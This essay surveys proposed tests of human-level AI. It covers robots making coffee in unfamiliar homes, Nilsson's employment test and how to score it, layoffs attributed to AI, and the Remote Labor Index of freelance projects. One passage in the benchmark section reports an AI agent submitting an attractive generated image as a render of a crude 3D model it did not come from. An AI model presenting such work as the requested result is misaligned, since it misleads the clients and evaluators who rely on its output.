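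Pouring requires constant correction while the liquid is moving, and a robot can't undo a spill. GPT-6 Astra often detected a failed action and tried something else, but it could not reliably recover from mistakes that were irreversible or had serious consequences. It also had trouble checking whether an action had worked, and could lose track of side effects, such as a refrigerator it had left open. The model is also slow, so its surroundings may change between when it looks and when it moves, which is dangerous around boiling water.

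Because the robot must get every step right, small error rates add up quickly. Suppose the task has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To complete the task 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time.

A robot that can correct its mistakes does much better. If it notices every failure and gets a second try, its chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 98%. If it can notice and reverse only half of its failures, its chance of completing all ten is about 77%. In practice, failures are also correlated. A robot that can't see well in a dark kitchen may fail at several steps there and at none in a bright one. For the same average error rate per step, this clustering means that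 nothing goes wrong in more homes.

### Robots that have made coffee

Around 2015, researchers at Cornell University had a robot make a latte on a machine it had never seen. Evertiq reports that they gave it instructions in ordinary language and a 3D scan of the machine. The robot was already in front of the machine, so it didn't have to find anything. Hernandez reports in *This roboservant will learn how to make you coffee* that the robot took about eight hours to make its espresso.

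Researchers at the University of Edinburgh built a robot that did more of the task. The robot, a single arm with seven movable joints, works without anyone steering it. It takes a spoken or written request and looks for a mug, working out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle in a set ratio, and adjusts if someone bumps the mug. But the university's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) gives no number of trials or success rate, and the robot did not have to enter a stranger's home or carry the cup to another room. The startup Sunday has shown its home robot, Memo, making espresso, but in the company's own kitchen.

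### Robots in unfamiliar homes

An unseen home is one whose data the developers did not use to train or adjust the robot. Rivière and Denain reviewed six household tasks and found in February 2026 that developers had shown reasonable reliability in unseen homes for only two, folding laundry and tidying. Cooking had the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad.

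Much of that early evidence came from the company Physical Intelligence, which in April 2025 tested its π0.5 model on chores such as putting dishes in the sink of an unseen home. The robot worked autonomously. On the tests closest to its training, it succeeded 83% of the time. When the company trained a version without the data that stationary robots had collected in many other homes, success fell to 57%. On less familiar tests, the full model followed instructions 94% of the time, and the version without that data only 33%. So the model seems to have worked in a new home largely because it was trained on data from many others. A later model from the company can carry out multi-stage tasks with various kitchen appliances in unseen places, which is closer to making coffee.

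The largest trial took place in September 2026. Figure, a Californian company, sent a humanoid robot into 30 homes it had not seen before in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy the living room, fold towels and make a bed. Figure's previous system could unload a dishwasher, but needed data from the place where it would work. The new one, Helix 2.5, had learned each chore elsewhere, and Figure did not adjust it between homes.

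Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules of Figure's test. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, within a minute each. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners lay within about an inch of one another. The data used to teach the robot these chores included none of the toys, towels or bedding in the test. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a run as a failure if anyone had to intervene for safety.

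Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's Kommersant column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from videos of people doing everyday things succeeded less than 10% of the time. The 56% is more impressive than it sounds because scoring was all-or-nothing. A robot that dealt correctly with each of 14 toys 96% of the time would finish the whole room only 56% of the time.

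But Helix 2.5 is still far below Hall's ten-year-old. If making coffee takes ten steps, a robot that succeeds in 56% of homes fails at about 6% of the steps, and one that succeeds in 90% of homes fails at about 1%. To reach 90%, Helix 2.5 would have to make less than a fifth as many mistakes. Figure has not reported testing it on coffee, hot water or anything else a robot can spill.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to making coffee, though its robot only handled coffee packets. *HomeBody* connected GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall, in a kitchen the robot had not seen before. The robot first explored the room with cameras and a laser scanner, and the model used the results to build a virtual copy of the kitchen as its memory. The model then carried out requests by choosing from a small set of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place,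 picking something up and opening a drawer.

In one task, the robot collected the coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice. In the other, someone said they had forgotten their medicine, and the robot found it in a drawer by searching its stored images. Nobody steered the robot, and the researchers collected no training data from the kitchen. But the researchers have shown only these two tasks, in a single laboratory kitchen, as Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* notes. The robot also stood still while the model computed its next action, and the motors in its fingers overheated during long use.

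In November 2026, Apple published the best success rate in unseen rooms. Hu and colleagues trained their system, HALO, on 300 hours of simulated episodes in a thousand computer-generated living rooms, offices and bedrooms, but no kitchens, and used no data from real homes. HALO succeeded in 91% of 360 trials in six real homes that nobody had scanned or mapped, using only its own cameras and other sensors, with no one steering. It walked to objects that people had named, sat on chairs, edged sideways through half-open doors, crawled under tables and pushed boxes. These skills would help a robot reach the kitchen, but none involves picking anything up.

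### The same weakness in simulation

Simulated tests also suggest that robots are better at reaching the kitchen than at working in it. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid and met the benchmark's thresholds for standing, walking and crawling. It fell well short of the threshold for opening a door and scored zero on the kitchen task in both runs.

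The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on a simulated G1 humanoid robot in November 2026. The models wrote code to direct the robot while separate software kept it balanced. They practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted them in scenes with a different layout and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

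All nine models earned full marks for moving through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none of them put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they got only five dishes into the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis warned the models that a dish was fragile. Seven of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, still broke it at least once, so it would be unwise to trust them with the cups in a stranger's kitchen.

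None of these trials, real or simulated, followed Hall's rules all the way from arriving at the door to serving the coffee. The robots that made coffee did not have to find their way through a stranger's home, and the ones that entered unseen homes did other chores. According to the prediction-market question, no robot has passed the test, and an Interactive Brokers article for investors gives 2034 as the median expert forecast. That forecast may be too cautious given how much robots improved in 2026, although no one has yet combined all the steps in one trial.

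### Could a coffee specialist pass?

Hall and his co-authors thought the test would be extremely hard to cheat on. Hall conceded that engineers might give the robot a database of every coffee maker on the market, but he thought that programming the movements for each one, in every possible kitchen, would cost so much that building a coffee maker into the robot would be cheaper. He argued that the only economical approach was to build a robot that could learn, and that such a robot could learn other chores as well.

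This argument still holds up fairly well, but it assumes that the alternative to general learning is programming by hand. Developers can now train a robot on one chore in many places and then test it somewhere new, as Figure did. A company could do the same with coffee and end up with a robot that makes it in almost any home but can't make toast. Hall would have to allow some task-specific training, since his ten-year-old also spends a week practising with coffee.

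The child needs far less practice than the robot, although Wozniak would add that the child has spent ten years learning how houses work. According to Леви, Figure's collection of videos of human behaviour grows by about 35 minutes every second, which comes to roughly 40 years of video a week. If human-level AI means learning as quickly as people do, passing the test after that much training is weaker evidence of it than passing after a week in a few kitchens.

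Hall described his test as a special case of Nilsson's employment test, but a single chore can't show that a machine could learn the other jobs in Nilsson's test. A simple improvement would be a second request after the coffee, such as toast or a boiled egg, that the robot's makers did not know about. A robot built only to make coffee would fail at once, while one with the general abilities Hall had in mind should at least make a sensible attempt.

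### Does it measure intelligence or hands?

In a reply to one of Hall's posts, Tim Tyler objected that a test of intelligence should not require building a robot controller, which is a separate and rather difficult problem. He thought games and puzzles would be purer tests. Hall reported that a few researchers at the workshop agreed, and he believed Minsky did too. They asked him whether a blind paraplegic isn't still intelligent.

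Hall answered in Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?* that AI researchers had made this mistake before. By the end of the 1960s their programs could play games, solve puzzles and do first-year calculus, and they expected seeing and moving to be a minor addition. But programs took another three decades to come anywhere near a toddler's ability to recognise a dog in a picture. Hall compared the early programs to a company with a board of directors and no factories or staff. A paraplegic is intelligent, he wrote, because the brain still contains the machinery that evolved to control a body. That machinery lets us imagine and predict what objects will do, and Hall thought we build most of our abstract ideas on it by analogy.

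So Hall thought a mind needs the machinery for controlling a body but not the body itself. He conceded that someone might build this machinery without starting from a robot, though he expected that to be harder. Language models are better evidence that it is possible than that it is harder. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra mainly as a model that operates computers, but Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how it can also specify exactly where a robot arm should move its gripper. Astra seems to have acquired a good deal of physical understanding without following Hall's recommendation to learn to control a humanoid body first.

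Still, Tyler was right that a robot can fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the group Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, taking a median of 16.6 minutes, and in all 10 with better software, taking a median of 4 minutes. Overheating finger motors also have nothing to do with how well a model understands a kitchen. But better hardware would not fix failures of understanding, such as forgetting that the refrigerator is open or not realising that the last action failed.

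After a failed coffee test, the testers could distinguish between these explanations by letting a person steer the same robot by remote control, seeing only what its cameras show. If the person can't make coffee with it either, the hardware is probably to blame. If the person succeeds easily, the robot's hands were good enough, and its makers should look for the fault in its software.

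## The employment test

A company could train a robot to make coffee in almost any home and still have a robot that can do nothing else. Nils Nilsson's employment test is much broader because it covers all the jobs that people do for pay. He proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test in a 2005 article in AI Magazine, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*

### What Nilsson proposed

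In a passage that the Foresight Institute reprints, Nilsson wrote that AI programs must be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Testers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. As *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out, he did not care whether a machine could fool anyone into thinking it was human. A machine could therefore admit to being an AI without hurting its result, which it could not do in the imitation game.

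Nilsson gave a sample of 22 occupations from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 according to his 2008 lecture slides. The sample includes financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal and marriage counselor, as well as roofer's helper, dishwasher, small engine repairer and home health aide. He expected some colleagues to complain that machines could never do all of these jobs. He would ask them what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

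That is true of humanity but not of any one person. Few roofer's helpers, for example, could examine a bank's accounts. MIRI, which leaned towards Nilsson's test in 2013, conceded that the test is a bit unfair for this reason, but thought that many unusually skilled people could learn nearly any job on a long list if they had a lifetime for each. It would be fairer to require a machine that can learn any ordinary job, which is close to what Nilsson wanted researchers to build.

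The 2005 article set no pass mark, but in a later interview Nilsson restated the question as when AI would do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people. He gave this a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. To reach 80% in his sample, AI would have to do 18 of the 22 jobs.

Nilsson also made clear that machines only need to be able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone employs them. One reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. Testers should therefore fix the list of jobs in advance. If the list included only jobs that people still hold, any job that machines took over completely would drop off it, and the score might never rise.

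Some later summaries make the test far easier. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* requires only that a machine do "an economically important job" as well as people do, so a good enough bookkeeping program could pass.

### Scoring by task and by job

Nilsson did not explain how to score a job that a machine can only partly do, and different scoring methods can give very different results. Suppose there are ten jobs, each with ten equally important tasks, and a system can do eight of the tasks in every job. The system scores 80% if we count tasks, but zero if we count only whole jobs, because every job still needs a person for the other two tasks.

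Another rule counts a whole job as automated once machines can do more than a certain share of its tasks. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". With a 75% threshold, the same system scores 100%.

| System | By task | By whole job | By job, with a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 80% of the tasks in each of ten jobs | 80% | 0% | 100% |
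| Does eight jobs completely and none of the other two | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Scoring by whole job is closest to what Nilsson asked, but it is harsh, since a system that did 99% of every job would score zero. Scoring by task can hide a serious weakness, because a system with a high score may still fail at the same thing in every job, such as calming an angry customer. Reporting both scores would be best.

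Similar choices affect forecasts. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Three years later an OECD study put the figure at 9%. Sendfull explains in *Principle #2* that Frey and Osborne treated each occupation as indivisible, while the OECD treated it as a collection of tasks. An occupation that looks easy to automate as a whole can still contain tasks that machines cannot do.

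Testers also have to decide what counts as doing a task. In its instructions for rating tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) separates the time AI saves from the work it completes. Under these instructions, the AI has completed the work if a person only checks the result briefly, but not if the person must substantially revise it.

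Suppose a paralegal takes ten hours to summarise a set of contracts, but only three with an AI draft that needs correcting throughout. The AI saves 70% of the time, so if the amount of work stayed the same, a firm with ten such paralegals could dismiss seven of them. Yet the AI could not replace any of them by itself, because every summary still needs a person to correct it.

### Brooks's elder-care worker and logistics planner

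In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks described two jobs in detail instead of counting jobs. He wanted a machine to do each as well as a person could be expected to.

The first is a robot that looks after an older man in his home for ten or twenty years. It cleans, cooks, and eventually helps him get out of bed and use the bathroom. To lift him when he is frail and perhaps confused, it must decide in a split second which movements are safe and will not frighten him. It also has to know which visitors to let in, and when to warn his daughter that he is in a bad mood. As he starts to forget words, it must work out what he means by "the red thing over there". If it notices one day that his pyjamas are wet, and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor, it must decide whether to respect his privacy and be able to explain its decision.

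The second is a planner, which can be pure software, that designs a dialysis ward for a hospital. It chooses the layout, machines, staff and opening hours. It has to realize without being told that visitors get bored in waiting rooms, and that bad traffic may delay several patients who cannot safely miss their treatment. It also has to defend the important considerations when managers want to cut costs, and answer an insurer's detailed questions. Brooks adds that this must be the first dialysis ward anyone has designed, so the planner cannot learn from thousands of examples.

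Testers could not apply that last condition literally, because many dialysis wards already exist and language models have been trained on text about them. They would need to choose a kind of facility that does not exist yet. A commenter on Brooks's essay raised another problem, that people usually do something new rather badly at first and then improve it. A planner that got everything right the first time would be superhuman. To address this, testers could give human planners the same assignment and compare the results.

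Brooks gives no pass mark. He compares the tests to a PhD, which nobody earns by passing a single multiple-choice exam, and says we would have to keep challenging and evaluating the machines over many years. We come to trust human carers in the same way, but the test would be so slow that developers might replace the machine several times before the evaluators reached a verdict.

The two jobs also show how much a short job title can cover. The elder-care job is close to "home health aide", which is one line in Nilsson's list.

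### How much of Nilsson's list can AI do?

Nilsson's 22 occupations give a rough idea of how far AI still has to go. Eight consist mainly of conversation or computer work: convention planner, financial examiner, programmer, sales engineer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer and marriage counselor. Another eight are mainly manual: cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, engine repairer, machine assembler and packer. The other six, such as receptionist, security guard and tour guide, normally require someone on site.

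Some of these choices are debatable. For example, a receptionist could greet visitors from a screen. But on this count, an AI system without a body could do at most 8 of the 22 jobs (36%), and it would need robots to get near 18.

AI cannot yet do all eight. Proofreading is probably the easiest to hand over completely, because nearly all of it is work on text. Freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game development are harder. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that the best AI agent completed 15.8% of the projects in the center's Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

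AI is further from being able to do manual jobs. In September 2026, Figure's humanoid robot succeeded in 56% of its attempts at three household chores, and a cleaner's job involves far more than three. In two earlier pilot studies for the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, experts assessed how well AI could do 13 tasks from certification and licensing tests in six occupations. They judged it capable of basic reasoning and language but limited at physically intricate work. AI has since improved a great deal in both areas, but it is still weaker at physical work.

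AI in late 2026 does not pass the employment test if passing requires doing 80% of jobs in full. It would score considerably higher if testers counted tasks instead, since it can do parts of many jobs that it cannot do completely.

An actual test would need some way to check whether a machine can do each job. MIRI suggested using vocational exams, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that tests designed for people can give misleading results for AI. An examiner has no reason to check an ability that every human applicant has, such as recognising a customer who comes back in a different coat, but a machine may lack it. A trial period with the same duties and supervisor as a new employee would take longer but be more likely to reveal such gaps.

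### Layoffs attributed to AI

Without such a test, one could look instead at whether AI is already replacing people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 12,742 cuts to AI in 2024, 54,836 in 2025 and 87,714 in the first five months of 2026, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026). In May 2026 they attributed 38,579 of 97,006 cuts, or 40%, to AI, as Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026) reports.

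The numbers then fell to about 14,000 in June, as implied by the first-half total of 101,743 in Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the year's leading reason for cuts, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026). In November, employers attributed 20,992 of 75,321 cuts (28%) to AI, according to Interfax. AI did not become less capable in June, so the monthly figures cannot closely track what it can do.

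The job cuts attributed to AI in the first half of 2026 are also small compared with the whole economy. They amount to fewer than one in 1,500 of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States.

Employers may have other reasons for blaming AI. Fabian Stephany, a researcher quoted by Outlook Business, suspects that AI makes a good excuse for layoffs that have little to do with efficiency. Investors may also reward companies that embrace AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) gives the example of the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI.

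An employer may truthfully attribute job cuts to AI without having a machine that can do those jobs. Some technology companies are spending less on staff to invest more in AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in a statement that the money for these roles is going to AI whether or not AI does the work.

The count could also be too low. It misses companies that don't replace people who leave, or that never hire people in the first place, because AI does the work. These effects would be hard to find in any list of announcements.

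Broader statistics do not show mass replacement either. US employers added 172,000 jobs in May, the month when AI-attributed cuts were highest, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Outlook Business. Daniel Keum, of Columbia Business School, called the wider labour market relatively resilient and argued that AI's effects were concentrated in industries such as technology. In November, forecasters expected the unemployment rate to remain at 4.2%. Office work shows some signs of an effect. The economist Ed Yardeni noted that layoffs in professional and business services were 150,000 higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, but that figure does not separate AI from the many other possible causes.

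### Why employment is a poor guide to ability

Nilsson asked only whether a machine could do a job, so under his rule it would not count against the machine if a person still held that job. The person might keep it because the law requires a human to do the work or take responsibility for it, because a robot would cost more, or because customers don't trust a machine with their children or their savings, however good its record.

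It is harder to decide how the test should treat work that loses its value if a machine does it. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* counts this loss of value as a human advantage, along with legal requirements. If clients want a marriage counselor who has been married, for example, a machine may give equally good advice and still not provide what they are paying for. Testers could reasonably leave such jobs off the list, as long as they decide this before they see how the machine performs.

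Conversely, a machine can take over most of the work without being able to do the job. A restaurant's dishwasher washes the plates, but it cannot collect them from the tables, scrape them or put them away. The restaurant reorganises the job around the machine and may need fewer people. Critics of the employment test object that machines usually change jobs in this way instead of filling them.

Automation can even increase the number of people in an occupation. Scholars Strategy Network cites the economist James Bessen's finding that in the nineteenth century power looms automated about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. With each yard needing only 2% of the previous labour, total weaving labour could grow only if people bought more than 50 times as much cloth, which they evidently did because it was cheaper. Employment alone would therefore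 have been a poor measure of how much of the work the looms could do.

Measures of how much AI affects an occupation have a similar weakness. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), the economist David Autor compares a crossing guard with an air traffic controller. Automation affects the controller's tools much more than the guard's work, but the controller's job still requires years of training. A job can involve a lot of automation even if no machine is close to doing it alone.

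This objection is strong against using layoffs or adoption as a score, but weaker against the test itself. A tester could put a machine into an unchanged human job even if no employer ever does. The arrangement would be artificial and probably inefficient, but it would show whether the machine could do what the person does.

*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* raises a different problem, which is that Nilsson counts only visible, paid jobs. A longer list of jobs could include unpaid work, such as caring for a relative. Unnoticed work is harder to include because it is part of every job and may not appear in the job description. For example, a receptionist may notice that a visitor is about to faint. A trial in a real workplace is more likely than a list of tasks to include such moments.

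### One system that learns, or thousands of programs?

Nilsson proposed building "educable" systems that could learn the jobs, in response to the objection that thousands of narrow programs might together pass the test. These systems would start with a limited but extensive set of abilities, including the ability to improve by learning.

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, is an example of what he wanted to avoid. Adams and colleagues point out that moving its technology to insurance or call-center work would have required extensive reprogramming. They compare this to performing brain surgery on a person for each new kind of task.

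In his answer, Nilsson recommends a way to build the machine but doesn't add a rule to the test, so the loophole remains. A tester who sees only finished work cannot tell whether it came from one system that learned a thousand jobs or from a thousand single-job programs.

Nilsson had already described a test that would close much of this gap. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he recalls a challenge he set in 1996 to build a robot that runs errands and does odd jobs in an ordinary office building. People who know only what its sensors and moving parts can do may ask it for anything they would reasonably expect of such a machine. It can learn from instruction, but nobody may reprogram it after it leaves the factory, and it must keep working for a year. Its makers could not write a separate program for every request because they would not know the requests in advance.

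When Nilsson proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors asked exactly what the robot would do, and "general purpose" seldom satisfied them. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, objected to the goal of human-level AI altogether, arguing that there is no shortage of humans and that AI need not imitate people any more than aeroplanes imitate birds. Nilsson replied that machines would be cheaper than people, so the economic pressure to automate human work would be irresistible.

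Language models have made the idea of thousands of separate programs less realistic. One model can now proofread a report, write software and summarise a contract, and GPT-6 Astra can also direct a robot arm. If AI passes the employment test, a few general systems will probably do most of the work.

Even so, a general model could succeed in each job because it was trained on many examples of that job. It would then be closer to a collection of specialists than to the quick learner that Nilsson had in mind. A tester could check for this by inventing a job after the model's release and giving the model only the instructions, practice and feedback that a new employee would get.

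## The remote-worker test

An AI passes the remote-worker test if an employer could hire it in place of someone who works from home. It gets a computer, a chat account and the instructions any new employee would get, and it has to do the job as well as a competent person would for months. This is roughly Nilsson's employment test without the manual and on-site jobs, which leaves about eight of the 22 occupations in his sample.

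Nobody has run the whole test, but researchers have measured parts of it, such as whether AI can complete freelance projects, short office assignments or a research team's everyday tasks. The results depend heavily on which part they measured.

### Altman, Aschenbrenner and the forecasters

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an early version of the test in a 2022 interview. He described AGI as the equivalent of a "median human" whom you could hire as a co-worker, and who could do whatever you would be happy for a remote co-worker to do at a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a competent programmer. The median human is a low standard for existing skills, since most people can't program, but learning a profession from scratch is demanding. An AI that wrote excellent software but couldn't learn an unfamiliar job would fail Altman's version.

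Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined an agent that joins a company like any new hire, messages its colleagues, uses the company's software and can work alone for weeks to finish a large project. He thought its economic effects might arrive quite suddenly, because companies could take on such an agent as easily as they take on a person, whereas they are slow to adopt tools that force them to reorganise their work.

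Forecasters have preferred a version with a numerical threshold. In a 2023 discussion, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Their median estimates ranged from 4 years (Kokotajlo) to 40 (Erdil). The threshold is clear, but many specialised agents could meet it together, whereas Altman and Aschenbrenner each describe a single worker.

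Any of these is easy to confuse with a weaker standard. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post from November 2026, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. By that definition, it calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but it adds that the definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

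### The Remote Labor Index

The most ambitious substitute for the full test is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. Most of the projects came from professionals on the freelancing website Upwork, who sold the researchers copies of work they had already done.

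Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and files and has to produce the finished work by itself. One project requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another requires an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for specified instruments, which took 30 hours.

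The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to about 29 hours and $600. The freelancers recruited for the index had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork, so the AI is being compared with experienced specialists. Altman's median human could not do most of these projects, and no single freelancer could do all of them. An agent could therefore fail most of the projects and still be more versatile than any of the freelancers.

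The 23 fields are about a third of the 64 on Upwork's list. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work whose results take a long time to appear (such as raising a website's search ranking), and work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They also left out anything that requires teamwork or talking to the client, such as tutoring. These choices help the AI by removing conversation and teamwork, but they also leave it with less of the writing and programming that language models do best, and more design, audio and video.

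### How people judge the work

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide independently whether a reasonable client would accept it. They give a score of 1 if the AI's work is worse and a client would reject it, 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and 3 if it is also better overall. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

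The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each comparison, and evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. That is a short time to judge a project that took a professional days, although a fault such as a missing file takes only seconds to find.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this shows little about their reliability because nearly all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers also rechecked every success, which is a better safeguard. Outsiders can examine only the ten public projects, because the other 230 are kept secret to stop developers from training on them. *Remote Labor Index*, a summary page from the research group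 Epoch AI, marks the benchmark "Not enough info".

Human evaluators are expensive, so the researchers also built an AI judge. They adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier agents, then tried it on two newer models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the AI judge accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of those by Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models well but greatly overstated how much they could do.

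In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which an architect would produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the model in the right software to discover that the picture didn't come from it, and AI agents are still poor at using such software.

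### Why most of the first attempts failed

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, succeeding on six of the 240 projects. The professionals had charged $1,720 for those six and $143,991 for the whole set, so Manus completed 1.2% of the work by value. The six projects averaged $287 each, less than half the average for the whole set.

Mazeika and colleagues classified the faults in the AI agents' work. They found that 45.6% of the work was poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% was inconsistent (for example, a house looked different from one view to the next). These figures add up to more than 100% because some of the work had several faults.

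Many of the faults were obvious. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had ordered 8 minutes. Scale AI describes a jewellery project in which the client supplied a picture of a ring and asked for the same ring with a differently cut diamond. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two images of new rings, which didn't match each other. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

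The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, advertisements, reports and interactive charts. In most of these, the agent could make something new from a short description. Agents did worse when they had to edit what the client already had or follow many exact specifications.

### From six projects to 99

The best automation rate has risen about sixteenfold since then. The table lists the leading agent at four dates, with its automation rate and the number of projects that rate implies.

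| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, give 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could assess only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes in 218 projects give 16.1%. The government later lifted the restrictions, and 38 successes in all 240 projects would give 15.8%. So 15.8% is almost certainly the complete result, with three successes among the 22 projects that had been missing.

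The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the leaderboard of 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as any other model, and more than twice as many as Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%.

Part of the improvement since 2025 is due to agents getting more time, software, money and feedback. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), agents in the original trials had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a spending limit of $30 per project. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.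 A separate AI critic reviewed each agent's work as a demanding client would, and the agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

The models also improved. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both used the July set-up, and Fable 5 completed 38 projects while Opus 4.8 completed 20. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped, but the Center for AI Safety set both budgets so that few projects would reach the limit.

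An employer would also have to pay for the failures. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, the total would have been $36,000 for 38 acceptable ones, or nearly $950 each, while the professionals charged an average of $600. The real cost was lower because most projects stayed within the limit, but the original paper's measure of savings leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts and on checking which attempts succeeded.

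The Center for AI Safety announced in November that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That doubling rate fits the past year, since four doublings of 2.5% give 40%. But the next doubling would take the score to 83%, and it can't double again after that because the maximum is 100%. The remaining projects are also likely to be harder than the ones AI has already completed. AI still has the most trouble with projects that have many files that must be consistent with each other, such as building plans.

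If the 240 projects were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2 would be about 35% to 47%. But the projects cover only the kinds of freelance work that the researchers could test, so 41% is not an estimate of the share of all remote work that AI can do.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

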